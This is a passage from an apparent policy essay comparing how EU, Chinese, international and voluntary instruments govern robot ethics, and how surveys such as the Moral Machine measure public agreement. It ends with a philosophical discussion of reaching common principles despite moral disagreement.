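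Most of the Regulation covers matters such as crushed fingers and emergency stops, but parts of it come close to ethics. Designers must deal with the psychological stress that a machine may cause people who share its space. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures, and tell its operators what it is about to do and why. Perlo and colleagues quote another clause, under which a machine may not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

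That clause is sensible for a robot that might wander into a stairwell, but it could also stop a home robot from helping in an emergency. If a robot sold for tidying kitchens hears its owner fall in the bathroom, going to look or ringing for help may lie outside its defined task. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by listing emergency help among the robot's tasks from the start. It then has to show that the robot can do this safely, which gives a firm that wants an easy approval a reason to leave it out.

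The EU's AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but its heaviest duties, those for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. An amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament said the delay was needed so that standards and support measures could be in place first.

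The same law removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Freshfields, a law firm, counts this among the most contentious points of the negotiations. Supporters argued that robot makers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of safety rules. In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes these as "health and safety requirements". The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, so if the Commission reads its task narrowly, the new rules may cover a robot's physical safety more fully than discrimination in its decisions.

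Toys and medical devices stay within the high-risk rules. Two robot dogs with the same software could therefore fall under different laws if one company sells its dog as a toy and the other as a household machine.

These dates change which laws apply to a single product, even if its behaviour stays the same. A home-help humanoid put on the French market on 10 January 2027 must meet the 2006 directive. A unit put on the market on 25 January must instead meet the Machinery Regulation, and one put on the market in September 2028 must also meet the Commission's new AI requirements. An engineer who uses a list copied two years earlier would therefore be working from the wrong law.

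The EU's Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to keep data about safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues call these rules contradictory, but a company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both, and the 2026 amendment makes the six-month rule largely irrelevant to machinery. Both rules are harder to reconcile with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. For example, a care robot's record of why it entered a bathroom at 3 a.m. is safety evidence, but it is also very private information about its owner. Perlo and colleagues add that consent barely works in public places, because a passer-by has no practical way to refuse being filmed by a robot.

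### China's guidelines and proposed standard

On 30 November 2026 China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. A subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee wrote them, according to Wen (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*. The guidelines set no penalties of their own. Gu (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, reports that they are for research institutions and researchers to consult.

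The guidelines rest on five principles: putting people first, safety under human supervision, privacy, fairness, and traceable responsibility. These are general enough to suit almost any country, but Chinese experts made them more specific in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (Liu, 2026). Li Tao of Nankai University explained that human safety takes priority when it conflicts with efficiency, and that supervision means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that definition, watching forty robots on one screen may not count as supervision.

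The detailed requirements are more distinctive. A robot must be clearly marked as a robot and must not misleadingly imitate a person. Someone must be able to pause, adjust or shut down the robot. Developers of highly autonomous robots have to define which decisions the robot may take alone and when a person must confirm. They should reassess the risks after a major update or a move to a new setting.

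For robots that keep people company over long periods, developers should assess whether users will become attached or find it hard to stop, and should build in a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment. An outsider could check this last rule fairly easily, because a reward for each extra minute of conversation, for example, would be visible in the training code. But a robot rewarded for high satisfaction scores could also learn to keep people talking, since lonely people may give high scores to a robot that never ends the conversation.

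Two days later a different ministry went further. On 2 December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, as Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* reports. Under the proposal:

- a humanoid would remind people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on;
- the user would have to confirm before any intimate physical contact;
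- the robot would limit "excessive" emotional companionship, would not lead users into emotional dependence, and would have a single control to switch off its emotional mode;
- each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever is responsible;
- the robot would protect private settings automatically, and its owner's data would be erased for good when it is scrapped.

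This is an early proposal. The public may comment from 3 to 9 December on the plan to write the standard, so its wording may change a good deal. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) describes it as one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids. Three manufacturers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft it. They know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in rules that their own products already meet.

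The rule on intimate contact shows how much work remains after states or ministries choose a principle. Almost everyone would agree that a robot needs permission to touch a person intimately. But a care robot that washes and dresses someone may touch her thirty times in a morning, and asking her to confirm each time would make it useless. Consent given on Monday does not cover Thursday, when she is in pain and wants to be left alone. Someone with dementia may confirm without understanding the request. The drafters will have to decide how long consent lasts, how a person can withdraw it and who can give it on her behalf.

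The limits on emotional dependence are the newest part. When Perlo and colleagues surveyed American, British and EU policy in 2025, they found almost nothing on attachment between people and machines. CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* describes how China had already begun to fill that gap for software in July 2026, with rules for companion services that work through text, images, audio or video. A humanoid adds touch and a constant presence in the home, so there is a fair case for stricter rules. But a widower who knows his companion is a machine may ask why anyone else should decide how fond of it he becomes. The proposal's answer depends on the word "excessive", which it does not yet define.

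The traceable code is easier to defend. Its precedent is an American law that, according to Perlo and colleagues, requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude. A code on a robot reveals much less than a live broadcast, and someone hurt by a robot in a shopping centre needs to know whose it was.

### Voluntary standards and declarations

No law directly requires manufacturers to follow the documents in this group, but some of them contain more about ethics than the binding ones do. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots, is an exception because it is mainly about physical harm. Perlo and colleagues report that the 2025 version stresses reliable sensors, ways of handling uncertainty, and checking a decision with more than one kind of sensor. For example, a robot handing over a cup of tea might check by touch as well as by camera that the person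 is holding it.

BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution first published in 2016, applies the methods of safety engineering to ethics. Under the standard, engineers list ethical hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence on a robot, then estimate the risk of each and reduce it, as they normally do with other hazards. Damage to psychological or social well-being counts as a harm. The method's main strength is that engineers already know it. But estimating a risk requires some idea of how bad the harm is, so people who disagree about how bad it is to deceive a confused patient will get different results from the same procedure. Few researchers are working on this. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of them on physical safety and fewer on standards or social and ethical questions.

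The five principles of robotics came out of a meeting that two British research councils held in 2010. Joanna Bryson, who thinks people should not build machines to which they would owe anything, was among the authors. The principles are a deliberate answer to Asimov's laws, because they address the people who make and use robots:

1. Robots should not be designed solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
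2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and it should be obvious that they are machines.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

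The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. It sets out eight general principles, including human rights, well-being, transparency and people's control over their own data. The document is too general to specify how a robot should behave, but the institute has since developed more practical standards from the same project, starting with IEEE 7000. Perlo and colleagues think these standards will have less effect because they are voluntary.

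UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has by far the widest support. All 193 member states, including China, adopted it in November 2021, though the United States was not a member at the time. It calls on states to ensure that people can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system imitating one, and can refuse the interaction. It also says that, as a rule, people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI systems. States report their progress to UNESCO but face no consequences if they make none.

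Such texts are worth taking seriously because a principle can win broad agreement long before any government is ready to enforce it. The demand that a robot should show that it is a robot appeared among the five principles in 2010, in UNESCO's recommendation in 2021 and in a planned mandatory Chinese standard in 2026. This does not prove that the Chinese drafters took the idea from either earlier document. However, a company that had followed the five principles since 2010 would have little to change in this respect if the Chinese standard came into force.

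### Armed systems

Binding law already covers armed machines. The laws of war require those who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to call it off if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. These duties fall on people, whatever weapon they use. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful. None of these rules specifies how much a machine may decide for itself.

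Governments have discussed that question in Geneva for 13 years, mostly under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the rules.

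The conference did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Many other states want a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for further talks, but that vote cannot override a single state's objection in Geneva.

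States have also long disagreed about what the rules should contain. Some want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could allow a commander to approve a type of target in advance and leave the machine to find it. If a commander sends out 20 drones for six hours to destroy radar vehicles, the first standard might require someone to approve each of the 20 strikes, while the second might require only one decision at the start, even if a school bus has parked beside a radar in the fifth hour.

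The civilian instruments do little to govern autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and the first of the five British principles has an exception for national security. A shared framework for care robots and cars could go ahead without waiting for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, as long as nobody presents it as covering weapons.

### Where the documents agree and clash

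The documents agree most about what manufacturers should do before and after a sale, and least about how a machine should behave in everyday life. None of them covers what a robot should reply when a daughter asks whether her mother has fallen, or whether it should mock a cousin's stammer on request. They have more gaps than conflicts, and a designer can avoid some of the conflicts by following the stricter rule, as with the year-long records. Others require a choice. For example, the UN rules for cars prohibit learning on the road, while the Machinery Regulation and the Chinese guidelines both provide for some robots that keep learning. The table covers the instruments as they stood in early December 2026, and "China (proposal)" means the humanoid standard that is open for comment.

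| Question | Agreement | Silence | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a machine show that it is one? | Five principles, UNESCO, Chinese guidelines and China (proposal): yes | UN vehicle rules | China (proposal) wants a constant reminder; the Chinese guidelines want a clear sign |
| Can a person stop it? | UN vehicle rules, Machinery Regulation and Chinese guidelines: yes | What it should do if nobody responds | How closely a person must supervise it |
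| How safe must a driverless car be? | UN rules and UK Act: at least as safe as a careful and competent driver | How to share the remaining risk among road users | US states set different conditions |
| May it go on learning after sale? | Manufacturers must control the risks | ISO 13482 and the five principles | UN rules exclude learning on the road; the Machinery Regulation and Chinese guidelines allow for it in robots |
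| May it encourage emotional dependence? | Chinese guidelines and China (proposal): no | UN vehicle rules and ISO 13482 | The five principles object to deception; China (proposal) also limits attachment without deception |
| Must it ask before intimate contact? | Only China (proposal) has a specific rule | All the others | None yet |
| What happens to its records? | UN rules and Machinery Regulation: keep safety data | Five principles | Safety law favours keeping data; privacy law and China (proposal) favour deleting it |
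| Can people find out who is responsible? | Five principles, BS 8611, UK Act, Chinese guidelines and China (proposal): yes | How to divide blame among several companies | Which company answers first |
| May it decide to kill? | The laws of war apply to whoever uses it | How much a machine may decide alone | Whether new rules should bind states |
| What should it do about family secrets or unkind orders? | Respect for privacy and dignity in general | All of them, on the particular case | None, because no document has a rule |

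## Measuring what people agree on

Treaties, standards and declarations record what governments, companies and experts have agreed. They rarely show whether a cyclist beside a driverless car or a care home resident would accept the same principles. A shared framework needs that acceptance, and researchers have tried to measure it in several ways.

Forcing people to choose between two bad outcomes shows which considerations outweigh others, but doesn't let people object that a consideration shouldn't count at all. They can raise that objection when asked directly about a policy, though their answers may depend on the wording. Asking what people would buy brings in their self-interest. Researchers can also compare published guidelines, which is easier than running a survey but covers only what organisations are willing to endorse publicly.

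### Forty million forced choices

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT and other universities opened in June 2016. Visitors see a driverless car that can't avoid killing one of two groups, each of one to five characters, and click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

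The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether a group is inside the car, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them.

In one dilemma a car's brakes fail, and staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Someone who keeps the car on course may want to save the boy, put law-abiding people first, protect passengers or avoid swerving. One answer can't show which. But the website combines attributes at random, so in other dilemmas the elderly people cross legally or the boy is the jaywalker. Over enough dilemmas the other attributes cancel out, leaving only the effect of age.

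The effect size is the probability of sparing characters with an attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with its opposite. For age it is 0.49, which corresponds to sparing the younger group in 745 of 1,000 dilemmas between a younger and an older group, and the older group in the other 255. The figure would be the same if everyone spared the young about three-quarters of the time, or if about three-quarters of people always spared them and the rest never did.

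Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine effect sizes:

| Preference | Effect size | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Stronger in individualistic countries |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
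| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | Similar in all clusters |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Similar in all clusters |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Some variation |

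The clusters come from a comparison of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some French-influenced territories. Respondents in richer countries with stronger institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, and those in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to status. Personal characteristics mattered much less. Among the 492,921 people who completed a questionnaire, none of the nine preferences reversed with age, sex, income, education, politics or religion.

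People therefore agreed more about the direction of each preference than about its strength, and differences in strength can change whom a car spares. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two adults. If one country gives a weight of 2 to saving the extra life and 1 to saving the younger person, its cars would spare the adults. A country with the opposite weights would have its cars spare the child, although both countries prefer to save more lives and younger lives.

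The Moral Machine's website also publishes country scores, which run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), the United States scores 0.68 on sparing more lives, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means that its preference was the weakest of 117 countries, not that its respondents were indifferent to numbers. The audit applies these scores to robots run by language models, in dilemmas where the stakes are high but nobody dies. This is doubtful, because someone who would save five strangers rather than one in a crash may still want a care robot to finish helping one resident before it turns to five others.

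The Moral Machine's visitors also chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues think they resemble internet-connected people interested in driverless cars more than whole populations. The scenarios gave every character's age and fate as certain, but a real car could not be sure of either. The researchers warned policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive. Others have since tried virtual reality, which may bring people's answers closer to what they would really do, as *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* explains.

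### When people can choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that forcing people to choose had produced some of these preferences. They asked readers to imagine a version that made people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that the public wants cars to choose victims by race.

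Their first study asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain general policy questions. About half had to choose which group a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but 97.9% of those with the extra option preferred equal treatment. With that option, support for saving children fell from 96.1% to 22.2%.

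The extra option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some people may have thought it meant nobody would die. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to describe a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). A smaller majority (61.1%) wanted it to ignore age, while 38.8% wanted it to save the young. Only 17.9% wanted the car to ignore the number of lives, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

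In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers reported previously unpublished data. After judging 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. It was also the most common for status, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. For species, number, age and obeying the law, most settings were clearly on one side of the midpoint.

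Paulo and colleagues say the sliders may have biased the answers, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's own earlier choices, and people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They also point out that "equal treatment" is ambiguous. A car that ignores how many people are in each group could stay in its lane or choose at random. With one person in one group and five in the other, a random choice would kill the five half the time, and almost nobody in these surveys wanted to save fewer people.

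Under both methods, people thought that cars shouldn't consider sex, fitness or status, and that they should usually save the larger number of people. The results differ on age, so a government could claim public support for opposite rules depending on which study it cited.

### Cars people approve of but wouldn't buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans between June and November 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

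The answers changed when people imagined buying the car. In another survey, 259 people pictured themselves in the car with a relative or a colleague. The median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 on a scale up to 100. Among those who imagined a family member beside them, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. Respondents still considered the second car more moral.

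A government could require every driverless car to save the greater number, so that nobody gained by choosing a model that put its passengers first. Most respondents disliked that too. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues feared that the rule could cause more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the rule would prevent 5 more. If the rule delayed their adoption by one year, it would take 200 years to save as many lives as the delay had lost.

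When these surveys were done, hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues said opinion might change. The gap between approval and purchase also probably matters less for taxi fleets than for private cars, because robotaxi passengers don't buy the car and may never ask how its software would treat them in a crash. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat what people call moral as a measure of what they will accept for themselves.

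In a newer experiment on trust, *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) surveyed 300 people in each of three countries, the United States, Mexico and China. Each person read one of eight randomly assigned descriptions, which varied the level of automation, the severity of an accident and whether the car protected its passengers or the greater number. In the United States and Mexico, programming cars to protect the greater number increased the trust advantage of fully automated cars when the accident was severe. In China it did so only when the accident was mild, and it undermined trust when the accident was severe. A manufacturer that advertised the same ethical programming everywhere might therefore gain trust in one market and lose it in another. But only about 38 people per country read each description, so the pattern needs a larger test.

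Some studies are smaller still. In *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025) questioned 52 people in the United States, 64 in Germany and 41 in Panama. Even in a random sample of 41, if half the respondents give an answer, about 35% to 65% of the population could support it.

### The same order in 42 countries

The Moral Machine's website also included questions about the trolley problem, an older set of thought experiments about killing one person to save five. In the Switch case, a bystander diverts a runaway railway wagon onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the wagon stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the bystander must push a large man off a bridge to stop the wagon.

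Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a separate study of 45 countries had broadly consistent results.

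Levels of support for sacrifice varied much more between countries, and were lower where it is hard to replace friends and partners (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 across the three cases). The researchers suggest that people there are more careful about holding opinions that make them look untrustworthy. They also found that the usual comparison of the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States is near the top of the Western range, while China and Japan are near the bottom of the Eastern range.

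Of the roughly 20,000 people who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college, so the sample was far from typical. This casts more doubt on the levels of approval than on their order, since an excess of young men seems unlikely to produce the same order in 42 countries. The result suggests that many people distinguish between harm as a side effect and harm as a means, though the physical force involved in pushing someone may also affect their judgments. A shared rule for machines could include that distinction, but the surveys don't provide a common threshold for when a sacrifice becomes acceptable.

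### Polls and rights

The philosopher John Harris considers the Moral Machine website useless for ethics. As Paulo and colleagues describe his view, societies work out public morality slowly, through history, literature and experience, whereas the site collects instant and ill-informed preferences. He compares using it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people what answer they would like.

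Human rights law strengthens the objection. It protects each person's life without discrimination, so a state cannot let cars sacrifice old people because a majority chose that online. The outcome would also depend on who voted. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly.

Defenders of these surveys accept that a majority may not override constitutional rights, but deny that this makes them worthless. Legislators routinely consider public preferences when they change the law. Experts have biases too, since researchers have found that moral philosophers' judgements also shift with the order and wording of cases. Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped design the Moral Machine, has explained that the aim was never to use polling to decide what ought to be done.

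A survey can be useful even when a government rejects the majority's view. Germany's ethics commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not weigh personal features such as age. The preference for sparing children doesn't refute that rule, but it suggests the government should explain the rule before a driverless car kills a child. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some researchers would go further and apply voting methods to survey data, while others favour a "hybrid" approach combining lay intuitions with expert judgement.

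Surveys deserve more weight where human rights allow several answers. For example, no human right determines how closely a delivery robot may pass a pedestrian or whether it should greet her, and the people who use the pavement are the best authority available on such questions.

### Agreement on paper

Ethics guidelines provide a different kind of evidence. For *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and counted how many mentioned each principle. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Freedom and autonomy, the principle behind the woman's refusal on the bathroom floor, appeared in only 34, and dignity in 13.

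Counting how often organisations mention a principle doesn't measure how much they would give up for it, or what they would do when it conflicts with another. The documents counted differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they bind and how to carry them out. The United States and Britain produced 34 of them, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The number of documents has grown considerably since then. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites one inventory of 167 frameworks and another of more than 800 policy initiatives.

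The word "fairness", for example, covers several different demands. Jobin and colleagues found that it was used to call for removing bias, including more people, sharing the benefits of AI, protecting jobs and letting people appeal against decisions. Suppose a care robot has 120 minutes each morning for four residents, one of whom cannot dress without help. Equal time gives each resident 30 minutes. Division by need might give her 60 minutes and the others 20 each. A third policy could send the robot to whoever calls first, which favours residents who can press the call button quickly. The home could describe any of these policies as fair, and a resident who lost time under it could disagree.

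Principles that seem compatible in a guideline can also conflict when someone designs a robot. If the robot recognises some residents' speech less well than others', its maker may need more recordings of people who speak like those residents, but privacy is a reason to collect fewer. Jobin and colleagues describe the same tension between larger, more diverse datasets and people's control over their own data. People can endorse both fairness and privacy in a guideline without choosing between them, but the maker has to decide how many recordings to collect.

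### What people expect of robots

We can learn little from crash dilemmas about a machine that cleans a station or helps someone out of bed. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) studied people who simply share a space with a robot. They showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city.

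On a seven-point scale, average acceptance was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German respondent would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese respondent only about 56 times in 100. The two countries differed more in how emotionally threatening people found the robot, with averages of 2.38 in Germany and 3.19 in Japan.

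The reasons for acceptance also seemed to differ between the two countries. Zeng and colleagues estimated that usefulness and interest directly increased acceptance among German respondents, while trust increased it and fear reduced it among Japanese respondents. Beliefs about what other people would approve of mattered equally in both countries. A single survey can't establish causes without strong assumptions, so designers can treat these estimates as hints, but not as established facts about either country.

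The result goes against the common idea that people in Japan are especially fond of robots, but other studies support that idea. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites research in which people in Japan viewed robots for elderly care more favourably than people in Ireland and Finland did. The robot's task may explain part of the difference between these findings. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* reports that people's attitudes in Portugal depended on the type of task and how intimate the care was, and that they were more willing to accept help with cleaning, laundry and shopping. A country's average attitude to robots can therefore hide differences between tasks, such as acceptance of help with laundry but not with bathing.

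Customs also affect finer details. Arab and German participants preferred different distances from a robot during conversation, according to *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*. *From Rights to Rites* (2026) notes that people in collectivist settings may take unrequested help at home as a sign of care, whereas people in more individualistic settings may find it intrusive. If a robot brings a blanket to someone who looks cold, one family may be touched and another may be uneasy that the robot was watching them.

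Nationality is a poor basis for setting a robot's behaviour. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites one study in which Americans and Chinese differed over how proactive a robot should be, and another in which people's own cultural values predicted their acceptance of robots better than their nationality did. A manufacturer that sold a "Chinese" and an "American" setting would misjudge many customers in both countries, and would do better to ask each household a few questions.

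The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers takes a similar position in the extracts on *A/IS culture and context* (A/IS means autonomous and intelligent systems) from its *Ethically Aligned Design*. It considers a universal set of norms for all machines unrealistic but also advises against tailoring norms completely to individuals. It says designers should study the community where a machine will work, including its vulnerable members, and stay within human rights. They should also ask people what they expect of machines specifically, because people don't expect the same conduct from a robot as from a person. For example, people may find it reassuring when a night nurse sits silently in the corner of a bedroom, but not when a robot does.

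### Principles, rules and single cases

Agreement is widest on principles. Most guidelines mention transparency, fairness and avoiding harm, though this is partly because such words leave so much open.

The best-supported precise rules are that a car should put people before animals, save more people rather than fewer, and ignore sex and social status. The evidence for ignoring sex and status is narrow, because Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and the slider data came from volunteers. People agree less on whether age should matter and whether a car should sacrifice its passenger.

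Agreement tends to shrink as a rule becomes more detailed, even if each detail is popular. Suppose a rule about falls specifies how long a robot waits, which signs of injury it checks, whom it calls and whether it sends video. If 80% of people accept each detail, and their opinions on the details are unrelated, only 41% accept the whole rule.

Single cases are the hardest to predict from existing data. None of these surveys asked about a woman who has fallen in her bathroom and refuses help, but a care-robot company could. It might write 16 versions of the scene by varying whether her speech is slurred, whether she has hit her head, whether she has fallen before and whether she left instructions. If 300 older people each judged 8 versions, each version would get 150 answers, enough to estimate opinion to within about 8 percentage points. Perhaps 85% would want the robot to call for help when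 her speech is slurred, but only half would when she speaks clearly and has left no instructions. The company could then make calling the default in the first case and ask each user in advance what the robot should do in the second.

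## Choosing common principles when people disagree

If a survey finds that half of older people want a care robot to call for help after a fall and half don't, someone still has to choose the rule. They could try to work out which group is right, or look for a rule, or a fair way of choosing one, that both groups can accept while still thinking the other mistaken.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on why

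The choice between these approaches raises a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what could make them true. Moral realists believe that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Relativists believe that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular society. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, so people would probably never agree on a shared framework if they had to settle the question first.

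*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that a shared ethics for machines doesn't have to wait for agreement on the true moral theory. It gives two reasons for not trying to build such a theory into machines. First, each of the main Western theories either has consequences that most people find hard to accept or leaves too many cases open. Second, someone who did find the true theory could not prove it to everybody else. People who think carefully and in good faith still reach different views about how to live, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. A company that built a single moral doctrine into its robots would be imposing it on people who had reasonable grounds for rejecting it.

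Realists can answer that agreement does not guarantee truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) describes a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check and because high and low guesses cancelled out, but moral errors may all lean the same way. In some parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma, so a machine that learned from the average opinion would learn the prejudice. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes much the same complaint about the Moral Machine as the philosopher John Harris does.

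Gabriel accepts much of this. He thinks nobody can work out what machines ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, and he warns against tying machines too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. But realism doesn't identify who knows the moral truth. Whoever wrote the rules on that basis could be as prejudiced as the majority, and harder to correct. The realist's argument therefore supports a framework that people can revise and that protects some rights from majorities, but not giving the job to any particular expert.

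Relativists object that if right and wrong depend on the society, a framework for many countries forces some societies to live by the standards of others. Gabriel replies that a simple relativism would let whoever governs a territory decide how machines treat the people there, including those they oppress. He adds that groups with different ideas of right and wrong have always come into conflict, and that advanced AI may be hard to split into national versions. A relativist can also accept a common rule without giving up relativism, as long as her own society has reasons to accept the rule.

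### Overlapping consensus

In what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, people who disagree about religion and philosophy agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons. For example, people may accept the principle that a care robot must ask before entering an occupied bathroom. A devout resident may accept it because her religion values modesty, the manager because frightened residents switch their robots off, and a visiting nephew because he thinks nobody should enter a private space without consent.

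Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. A person who accepts a rule only because she lacks the power to change it will drop it once she gains that power. People in an overlapping consensus think the rule is right, so it should survive a change of government or the sale of the company that makes the robots.

Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for such a consensus between countries. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state or as a proven way to reduce suffering. Philosophers have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. However, the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things. A right not to be assaulted forbids a robot from holding an old man down to wash him, but it doesn't determine how often the robot should offer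 him water. A right to good care would give more guidance but has less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, and it is not obvious how they apply to a robot in someone's home.

A more general worry is that people may agree only on the words. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes an overlapping consensus as a problem situation rather than a solution. Suppose a resident with dementia doesn't answer when the robot asks to come in. The three supporters of the bathroom principle may each want something different, and more discussion may reveal that they disagree more deeply than they thought. Leaving the decision to the robot wouldn't help, because they would argue about whether its decision was legitimate.

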